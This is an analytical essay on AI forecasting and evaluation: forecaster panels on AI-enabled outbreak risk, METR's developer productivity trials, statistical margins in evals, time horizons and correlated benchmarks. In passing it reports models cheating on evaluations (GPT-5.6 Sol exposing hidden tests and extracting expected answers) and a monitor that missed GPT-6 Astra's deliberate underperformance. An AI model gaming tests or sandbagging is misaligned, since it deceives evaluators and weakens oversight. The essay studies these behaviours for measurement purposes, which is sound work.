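The institute also asked the 77 forecasters for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of the panel said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

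This is a small change for such a surprising result. The respondents did think the trial mattered. When they imagined a repeat in which 25% of people with language models succeeded and 5% of those without, their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%. When they imagined half of all participants succeeding, it was 1.3%. But whether an outbreak happens depends on more than a beginner's skill, and the trial provided no evidence about how many people would want to cause one.

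The later panel's initial estimate of 0.3% is surprisingly low, because the institute ran this survey after researchers had found that o3 matched the virologists, a result that the earlier panel's median expert had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The later question was worded slightly differently, but it counted more kinds of outbreak, which should have made the estimate higher. The two panels also had different members, and some in the later group may not have known about o3's result, or may have doubted that a written test reveals much about practical danger.

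Parry and colleagues reported a much narrower range of opinions about the risk after the second survey. The respondents had seen both the trial's result and one another's forecasts, so we cannot tell from the survey which of these narrowed the range. The result may have settled some disagreements about how hard laboratory work is for beginners, but people also tend to move towards a group's answers when they see them, as the early Delphi panels did. Nobody can yet check whether the narrower range is more accurate.

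The respondents' forecasts for a repeat of the trial also fell sharply. They expected 7% of the group with language models to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may have overreacted, since four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true rate of anything from about 1% to 13%, and the models have improved since the trial. A repeat would test these forecasts, but an estimate of a 0.2% risk is almost impossible to check, because the absence of an outbreak in 2028 would hardly distinguish a forecast of 0.005% from one of 1%.

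### Experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied people at the other end of the skill range. METR recruited 16 experienced software developers to do 246 tasks on large projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

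| Source | Change in time needed when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured | +19% |

The outside experts had received detailed information about the trial's design, the software projects and the developers' experience with AI. METR also offered most of them up to $50, and the rest up to $100, depending on their accuracy. They still predicted that AI would save a lot of time, when it slowed the developers down. The trial was small, but its 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, well away from all the forecasts.

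The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. They had finished thousands of tasks over years of programming, which gave them plenty of feedback about how long different tasks take. They had almost no feedback about the effect of AI, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. This may be why they still believed after the study that AI had saved them time. Heuer had the same worry about analysts who see an event turn out as predicted but cannot tell whether their reasons were right.

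METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. According to METR (2026), ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR called this very weak evidence about the size of any improvement. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

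METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than these figures, because the missing people and tasks are those AI is likely to help most. The original forecast of a 24% saving lies within the interval for the returning developers, so although it was clearly wrong about the tools of early 2025, it may be right about those that came soon after. The developers' forecasts may also contain some information about where AI helps. TFD (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial benefit.

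### How firm is the pattern?

More accurate forecasts of test scores could have made the forecasters' predictions of practical help less accurate. If they had known in advance how well AI models would do on tests, they would probably have expected the models to help beginners and programmers even more than they did.

However, only two trials support the claim that panels overestimate practical help, and both used models from the first eight months of 2025. Part of the error in the laboratory forecasts was also unrelated to AI, since the panel overestimated how many people would succeed with the internet alone. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social-science experiments too. The panels may therefore have overestimated language models because forecasters generally expect too much from whatever a trial is testing. Forecasters could correct for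 this by checking how often earlier trials found large effects, which is the sort of method the Good Judgment Project taught in its hour of training.

Some forecasters have made the opposite mistakes. In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, recorded predictions for the end of 2025 that overestimated progress on almost every test. But she expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion. She suspected that the survey had given her too low a starting figure. Revenue is also a rough measure of usefulness, because customers may pay for tools that save them less time than they think.

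Cotra predicted a top score of 169 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests, at the end of 2026. The record was 154 and had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the trend rule from the Persuasion Tournament would give almost the same forecast.

Large groups have done well on some AI questions. Metaculus analysed all the AI-related forecasts on its website and found that its users' combined forecasts and its own weighted version both clearly beat naive guesses. The company was assessing its own product, in response to a critic who had called its performance on yes-or-no questions close to chance. Beating a naive guess is a low standard, since the individual forecasters in the Persuasion Tournament could not beat a simple trend.

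### The missing comparison group

None of these projects asked a similar group of people to forecast the same events without the panel's procedure, so the records can show whether the forecasts were accurate, but not whether the procedure made them more or less accurate. The tournament's participants forecast AI poorly after four months of structured debate, but they might have done even worse without it.

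The researchers mostly compared different kinds of people. Superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial better than virologists did, and domain experts predicted AI test scores better than superforecasters did. Members of the public in the tournament's comparison sample followed a different procedure from the main participants, but they also differed in education, experience and motivation. METR's outside experts only answered a survey, so we can't learn anything about the value of discussion from their error.

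The tournament provides one clean test of structure. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation without adding information. But a median cannot correct an error that nearly all forecasters share, and they seem to have shared one on the AI questions.

Weighting people by their past accuracy would not obviously have helped with the larger questions either. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and estimates of the main risks to humanity. In the laboratory study, the 15 people who had best predicted the trial still disagreed widely about the risk of an outbreak, and their initial median estimate was 0.18%, not far from the whole panel's 0.3%.

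A repeat of the laboratory trial could fill the gap. Before it began, the institute could randomly divide a new panel into four groups. One would see the first trial's result, another would see other people's forecasts, a third would see both and the last would see neither. All four would then predict the repeat's results, and comparing their accuracy would show how much the old measurement and the exchange of forecasts each helped. But a panel of 65, the number who completed the second survey, would leave only about 16 people in each group, and a single trial would supply only a few outcomes to predict. The institute would need a larger panel and several trials to detect anything but a large benefit.

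## When does plentiful evaluation data weaken Heuer's argument?

The laboratory trial took eight weeks to produce a few numbers for forecasters to learn from. Testing an AI model directly can produce thousands of results in days, and the tester can then change something and test again. Heuer's doubts about extra information depend partly on the very different conditions he worked under. In the preface to his book, he described his subject as judgements based on "incomplete and ambiguous information". His analysts could not replay an event to see whether it would happen again, seldom learned why a prediction had come true, and had to read and weigh the reports themselves.

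### Repeating a test

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and a tester runs it n times independently. The tester's estimate of p has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

If a model's true success rate p is 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 runs and about 2 with 2,000. The difference matters when a developer has to compare the result with a cut-off. If the cut-off is 60%, the model will reach it by luck in about a quarter of 20-run tests, but almost never in 2,000-run tests.

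The extra runs give a more accurate value for a variable the tester already knows is important. Heuer thought this kind of information did improve judgement. His political analysts could rarely get it, because a government makes a particular decision to invade or not only once, so they could not observe the same decision 2,000 times.

The 2-point margin applies only to the task in the test, however, and developers usually want to know how a model will do on similar tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection. If there are n tasks and the model attempts each one K times, the variance of its average score is

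[variance between tasks + (average variance between runs of one task)/K] / n

More runs shrink only the second term in the brackets. The table applies the formula to tasks on which the model's success rate averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.35 between tasks.

| Test | Total runs | 95% margin for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 1 run each | 40 | 15.5 points |
| 40 tasks, 6 runs each | 240 | 11.7 points |
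| 40 tasks, 50 runs each | 2,000 | 11.0 points |
| 40 tasks, endless runs | unlimited | 10.8 points |
| 160 tasks, 1 run each | 160 | 7.7 points |
| 2,000 tasks, 1 run each | 2,000 | 2.2 points |

Rerunning the same 40 tasks any number of times still leaves about 11 points of uncertainty. Running 82 different tasks once each would leave slightly less.

Real tasks may vary even more than this. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks averaged 50%, the standard deviation of success rates across tasks would be at least 0.41. The true spread is probably a little smaller, because METR normally runs each task six times, which is too few to show that a model always succeeds.

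Tasks can also overlap. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get them all wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error (the typical sampling error of the average) was about three times the usual estimate. The questions therefore gave only about as much information as a ninth as many independent questions. A panel has the same problem when its experts read the same reports. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, warns that a single model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

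Adding tasks is slower and more expensive than adding runs, because someone has to design each task and, ideally, pay skilled people to complete it. In January 2026, METR increased its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but the estimates for the best models remained very uncertain. Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record* gives METR's first estimate of that model's 50% time horizon as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from six hours to nearly 98. When a model succeeds at most of the shorter tasks, its limits can be measured only on the few longest ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer.

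### Failures too rare to see

A developer may also want to know about behaviour that never occurred in testing. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 900 test requests, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as one in 300. At that rate, 90,000 similar requests would produce about 300 dangerous answers.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from the same requests by estimating each one's chance of producing a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether the model refused. A model's answers vary, so even a request that it refuses almost every time may have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. In most of their experiments, they estimated this chance by calculating the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful text, which takes much less computation than sampling answers until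 that text appears.

Jones and colleagues then looked at how the highest chance grows with the number of requests. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ chance of working, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent halves, from −8 to −4, when the number of requests grows tenfold. They assume that this pattern continues, so the most dangerous request in 10,000 would have a 10⁻² chance, and the most dangerous in 100,000 a 10⁻¹ chance, or 10%. The developer could therefore predict a serious weakness from a test of 1,000 requests in which even the most dangerous one worked only once in 10,000 attempts.

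A small error in the starting estimate can change the forecast a lot, though. If the estimate for 1,000 requests had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 would have been about 1% instead of 10%. The method fits its line to only the ten highest chances in the test, so one unusual request can shift the forecast.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of tests, some starting from only 100 requests, 72% of the forecasts for the most dangerous request were within a factor of ten, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler statistical method had an average error of about a factor of 250 and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared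 with 34% for the method they were testing.

These errors would be unacceptable in most forecasts, but it is still useful for a developer to learn that a risk is about one in 100 rather than one in a billion. But the method assumes that later requests come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues had a language model generate all the requests from fixed instructions. Real attackers learn from failed attempts and share tricks that work, and a larger sample of the old requests would not reveal a new trick.

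### Changing one condition at a time

Heuer also valued information about which variables matter and how they are related. Political analysts must learn this from a handful of past crises that differ in dozens of ways. Someone testing an AI model can hold the model and tasks constant and change one condition, such as the time allowed, the tools or the instructions. Bridgewater did this when it removed the search engine from its forecasting system.

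Evaluation results can depend heavily on the test conditions. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The model solved about 33% using simple software that let it run commands and edit files, and 62% using the best publicly known software. Sampling error on 500 problems is only about 4 points, so more runs with the simple software would have produced a very precise estimate of 33% without showing that the model could solve almost twice as many problems.

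That comparison shows that the software mattered, but not which part of it did. The best systems often let a model make several attempts, use more computing power and follow instructions written for the test. Testers could find out what caused the improvement by adding these features separately.

Running both versions on the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose each version's success rates have a standard deviation of 0.35 between tasks, and the two versions' rates have a correlation of 0.8 because hard tasks tend to be hard for both. If each version ran on a different set of 40 tasks, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, no matter how many times each task was rerun. Using the same 40 tasks for both would reduce the margin to about 7 points.

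An experiment like this can distinguish between explanations that a single score cannot. For example, a model might fail because it lacks the ability or because it runs out of time, and the tester can check by giving it more time. The codebreakers at Midway had to get the Japanese navy to respond without knowing it was being tested. Once a tester with access to the model has thought of the other explanation, they can run a similar experiment in an afternoon.

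### Reading every transcript

Heuer had another reason to doubt that analysts would benefit from more reports. In *Do You Really Need More Information?*, he quoted a psychologist's suggestion that people seldom consider more than one or two factors at once, but believe they take many into account because they remember considering each one at some time. Slovic's handicappers had this kind of trouble with 40 variables, and a test of an AI model can produce a thousand transcripts, each recording hours of work.

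Software can read every run in an evaluation. When METR measures a time horizon, it collects about 1,000 runs, then uses language models and keyword searches to find reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Staff also look for these hacks, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR settles the scores.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and the software flags 90% of those runs and 2% of the honest ones. It will flag 45 runs correctly and 19 wrongly. People can then read 64 transcripts instead of 1,000 and miss only five cases of cheating. These checks can matter a great deal, since the score METR (2026) measured for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

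The software applies the same instructions to every transcript, however many there are. But if it misses a particular kind of cheating, it may miss that kind in every transcript. The monitor that missed most of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate underperformance would not have become more reliable by reading ten times as many transcripts. People still need to read a random sample of the transcripts that the software did not flag.

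METR combines the scores from its runs with a formula, fitting a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a task takes a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Dawes also used a formula for this step, but METR has automated part of the scoring as well. A fixed scoring rule and a formula are both structured analytic aids, so plentiful data makes some aids more useful.

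### Forecasts that resolve within a year

Heuer's analysts got little systematic feedback, but forecasts of AI test scores can often be checked quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted results for the end of 2025. In AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), the organisers were already comparing the forecasts with new scores by spring 2025.

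A forecaster who uses an explicit formula can get feedback even faster by backtesting, which means hiding the latest results and checking whether the formula would have predicted them. Political analysts cannot properly backtest their own judgement, because they cannot forget what happened.

The formulas rely on the fact that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. A scaling law relates a model's performance to the resources used to build it, such as computing power. Researchers usually find one by training a series of models of different sizes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used about 100 public models that other people had already trained.

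"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" found that a few underlying abilities explained the models' scores, and that families of models differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computing power into those abilities. It also predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which require a series of actions, from its results on simpler tests.

Pimpale and colleagues adapted this approach to predict the best score that any model would achieve. Their formula has two steps:

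1. Fit a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a test score. On this curve, each equal rise in the rating multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. If a rise doubles the odds, it takes a model from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%.

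The researchers backtested six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and testing it on newer ones. The two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the release date. One alternative, which replaced the Chatbot Arena rating with a summary of scores on other tests, had a slightly lower error, 8.2 points, but those scores were not available for all the leading models.

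In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026. The survey covered the same three tests, so its median answers can be compared with the formula's forecasts. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied, and a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Formula | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
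|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula and the survey were both a little too high on the programming test and much too low on the hacking test. The formula was closer by 1 point on programming and 4 points on hacking. On RE-Bench, the survey was nearly exact and the formula was far too low.

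The RE-Bench comparison is biased against the formula, because Pimpale and colleagues had only results that METR obtained with little effort to improve the software around the models. They warned that this might make the forecast too cautious. The final score is also doubtful, because it comes from a model that attempted only five of the seven problems.

The survey respondents may also have had an advantage. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and later answers were generally more optimistic. Some respondents argued that RE-Bench was well suited to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their formula almost entirely to older kinds of model. They said that reasoning models might progress faster than they predicted, but their formula had no term for this change.

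More detailed thinking did not always make people's forecasts more accurate. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The forecast was made only months ahead, but its error of about 10 points was larger than both of the SWE-bench Verified errors in the table.

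Three results are too few to show whether formulas or people forecast better, especially since both missed in the same direction on the first two. The formula also gave a wide range for when models would match experts on RE-Bench, with a best estimate of around December 2026 and a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date fell inside that interval, but a range of nearly eight years would be little help to a developer deciding when to prepare safeguards.

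Its uncertainty was so large partly because there are few leading models. Developers can run each model thousands of times, but each model adds only one point to the trend. Some backtest periods were only two months long, so the backtest provided little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

### When the trend changes

METR's best-known forecast shows what can happen when the rate of progress changes. In 2025, METR estimated that the 50% time horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 207 days, then 346 days later, on 5 February 2026, it would be

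1 hour × 2^(346/207) ≈ 3.2 hours

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on that day. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) puts the model's horizon at about 12 hours, nearly four times the forecast. Growth from one hour to 12 in that time implies a doubling about every 97 days.

METR had changed its tasks and software in the meantime, but this explains only part of the gap. Even if the change had raised Opus 4.6's horizon by 55%, as it did GPT-5's, the horizon would have been almost eight hours under the old method. METR also found an error in its statistical model, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing the error reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Taking 20% off the lower end of the first interval for Opus 4.6 still leaves 4.8 hours, well above the forecast.

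Running the older models more often would have measured their abilities more precisely, but it would not have prevented the mistake, because it would not have shown that their successors would improve faster. METR's data did hint at faster improvement. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the original report noted that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, though only six data points supported this. Those rates give a forecast of 4.8 to 14 hours for Opus 4.6, which includes the 12 hours METR measured. The forecast therefore depended on whether the forecaster trusted the long trend or the short recent one, and the data could not yet settle that choice.

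The expert panel may have repeated this mistake when forecasting the 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours. The old trend, a doubling every 207 days, gives almost the same figure, 3.5 hours, when extended from the 1.5-hour record at the start of the survey. Doubling every 97 days gives more than nine hours. However, the experts may have reached their figure without using the old trend.

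Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This cannot explain the surprise over Opus 4.6, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed that easier range, and if anything it makes the later acceleration more impressive.

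The same trend may greatly overstate progress on work outside the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared it with data on how OpenAI uses its models internally. He found that the length of real research tasks the models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. He used little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures.

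The rate may have changed again since METR's 2025 forecast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a METR estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. A forecaster who had learned in 2025 how much Anthropic's researchers were starting to rely on its models would have had a reason to expect faster progress. Another thousand runs of the existing models could not have supplied that reason.

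## When does plentiful evaluation data leave the judgement open?

A developer can have thousands of test results and still not know whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. The tests may all measure much the same thing, or the score may depend on a disputed scoring rule. Some tests are too easy or broken, and even a sound test may measure something other than the dangerous ability. Running the same tests again seldom helps, but a different kind of test sometimes does.

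### Tests that repeat one another

Models that score well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to score well on others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 versions of leading models with scores on all 12 benchmarks studied. The average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, and a single common factor, like one overall rating for each version, accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75% for ten benchmarks and 156 models. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found 95% for 23 cybersecurity tasks and ten models in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*.

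Some test collections therefore measure far fewer separate things than they appear to. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) calculated that the six benchmarks on one popular leaderboard behave like about two separate measures. Two of the six had a correlation of 0.96 with each other, so the leaderboard's average counted nearly the same thing twice.

Under Clemen and Winkler's formula for correlated sources, ten tests whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide as much information as about 1.2 independent tests, and adding more such tests can never raise that figure above 1.25. The formula uses the correlation between the tests' errors, which can differ from the correlation between their scores. If a developer only wants to know a model's general ability, agreement among ten tests is useful, because averaging them cancels out the quirks of each. It is less useful when the threshold concerns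 a particular ability that none of the tests measures directly.

Suppose this ability has a correlation of 0.8 with every test, and the tests have the same correlation with one another. Together, m tests then explain this share of the differences between models in the untested ability:

m × 0.8² / [1 + (m − 1) × 0.8]

One test explains 64% of the differences and ten explain 78%. The limit is 80%, so at least a fifth would remain unexplained however many tests were added. Zhu's data closely fit this pattern. The formula gives 77% for eleven tests with a correlation of 0.79. Zhu predicted scores on each of four tests of professional or practical work from the average of the other eleven benchmarks, which explained 77% of the differences.

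In Heuer's terms, another general benchmark mostly adds detail about a variable the developer has already measured, although it looks like an additional variable. He expected little benefit from either. If OpenAI's four biology tests are as closely related as most benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra's passes on three of them should count for less than three separate confirmations.

Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI, which found a median correlation of 0.73 in its own collection, warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 75% to 60%, though the size of the fall was very uncertain. Using two very small samples, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained 92% of the variation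 on four benchmarks among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released since September 2024.

If recent models do differ in more ways, each test provides more information that the others don't, but the tests are worse at predicting an untested ability. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, ten tests would explain only 45% of the differences between models in an untested one.

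The reason for the correlation also matters. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that a single underlying ability may make a model better at everything, or that many unrelated abilities may rise together because developers work on all of them at once. In the first case, a high general score is a warning about dangers that nobody has tested. In the second, it is little evidence about an ability the developer has never trained. Benchmark scores look much the same either way, so choosing between these explanations is conceptually driven analysis. Epoch AI found weak evidence for the second. Claude models were unusually good at tasks involving a series of actions, which Anthropic had concentrated on, but not at advanced mathematics.

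A developer can learn more from its next test by choosing one whose results its existing scores do not predict. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, for a total of about 300,000 runs. Every benchmark outside the 12 most distinctive had a correlation of at least 0.7 with at least one of those 12. Difficulty was a poor guide to which tests added new information. Some hard programming tests were largely predictable from other benchmarks, while specialised tests such as LabBench, which covers biology research, were not. A developer worried about biological weapons would probably learn more from a test like LabBench than from another hard general exam.

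### Eleven hours or 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests its final answer had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon depends on how the scorer treats runs with cheating.

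| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

More runs would not show which rule to use for scoring cheating, because each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures the length of task that Sol completes as the tester intended. This may understate the model's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it had not found a shortcut. If cheating counts as success, the result is the length of task that Sol can pass by any means, and someone worried about hacking might even treat the cheating as evidence of a relevant skill. More runs would still narrow the intervals, and they might produce some attempts without cheating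 at the long tasks for which METR had no data left after discarding the cheating.

People have to agree on what the variable is before they can use Heuer's third type of information, a corrected value for a known variable, which otherwise seems to fit this case.

A rule set in advance prevents a tester from choosing the most convenient answer. METR had such a rule, which gave a figure of 11.3 hours, but METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. METR therefore did not believe that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

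That was a reasonable use of the evidence, but a long-term trend had recently underestimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by a factor of almost four. Structured judgement could have helped. If several METR researchers had separately estimated the probability that Sol met the threshold, readers would know how much doubt remained.

METR could also fix the tasks so that the shortcuts no longer work, then retest the model. It suspects that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, and could check this by changing only the wording.

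Cybersecurity benchmarks contain both plain mistakes and real disputes about scoring. Berriche and colleagues found one benchmark that stopped recording a model's answer at the first line break. For the model Qwen3.6, the break came while it was still reasoning, so the benchmark recorded nothing. Fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. The original score was clearly wrong, and anyone who read the empty answers could have found the fault.

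Berriche and colleagues also compared two pairs of very similar tasks that ranked the same ten models quite differently. The agreement between rankings was 0.29 for one pair and 0.24 for the other, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The rankings differed mainly because the tasks had different rules for partly correct answers and for alternative names for the same thing. Either convention may be sensible, depending on what the score is for, so a developer should choose one before seeing the results.

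### Missing and broken tasks

METR has few tasks long enough to test the limits of the best models. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks were meant to take people 16 hours or more. If a model solved all five, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. So the test could hardly distinguish a model that completes half of such long tasks from one that completes nearly all of them.

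METR (2026) noted in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of statistical method as models reached the top of its range. When hard tasks are scarce, a minor choice of method can therefore change the answer substantially.

Broken tasks cause a different problem by making a test look harder than it is. Shi and colleagues selected tasks that three leading models solved in at most a third of 18 attempts, then had software and people check whether the tasks were really difficult. Across more than 30 benchmarks, the human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. The 18 attempts could not have revealed this, since a model fails an impossible task just as consistently as a very hard one.

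One rejected task came from SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark. The task's scoring program required specific labels and log messages that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution would fail. In four tasks from another benchmark, the scoring program waited for simulated events that never happened, and every attempt ran out of time.

Faults like these matter most near a cut-off. If five out of 100 tasks reject every correct answer, no model can score above 95%, so none can reach a developer's cut-off of 96%.

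Asking several models is not a reliable way to find the errors. Berriche and colleagues looked for questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated check of 998 such questions confirmed an error in only 24%. In 65%, it found that the official answer was right and most of the models were wrong.

Finding a broken task gives a developer a corrected value, the kind of information Heuer thought worth having. The remedy is mostly better measurement, and it often works. METR (2026) introduced a larger task set in January, which significantly narrowed its intervals for recent models. Shi and colleagues repaired or removed faulty tasks until they had 82 good ones from 29 benchmarks. The best combination of model and software they tested solved 28% of these, so the new test leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. But the work needed 14 human reviewers and a panel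 of senior ones, and the reviewers used a fixed list of criteria, which is itself a structured analytic aid.

New tasks may not keep up with the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### What the tests leave out

A test can have plenty of sound, difficult tasks and still be a poor guide to the ability the threshold describes. The critic Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. Software can score all of them automatically, so they require less sensible value judgement. The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with others, and few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that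 people at work often have to decide what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

METR has tried to test this kind of ability directly. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding more coding tasks would not have revealed these weaknesses. The laboratory trial with beginners was similarly informative because it measured practical work, which written biology tests could assess only indirectly.

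These examples support the reply that evaluators often need better measurement more than help with judgement. However, realistic tests still require some judgement. A program can check whether code runs, but somebody has to decide whether a research idea is useful. For such tasks, it would help to have several people grade the work separately, without knowing whether a person or a model did it.

Even exceptional access to data can leave much unsettled, as with Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic set the threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff.

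METR put the overall speed-up at about twofold (range 1.3 to 3) and attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the threshold had apparently already been crossed.

The answer depends on whether the threshold applies to the total speed-up or only to AI's contribution. METR's central estimate of the total speed-up is exactly at the threshold of 2. But if AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. AI then multiplied the rate by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, which is below the threshold. METR's range is wide enough to allow either answer under either definition.

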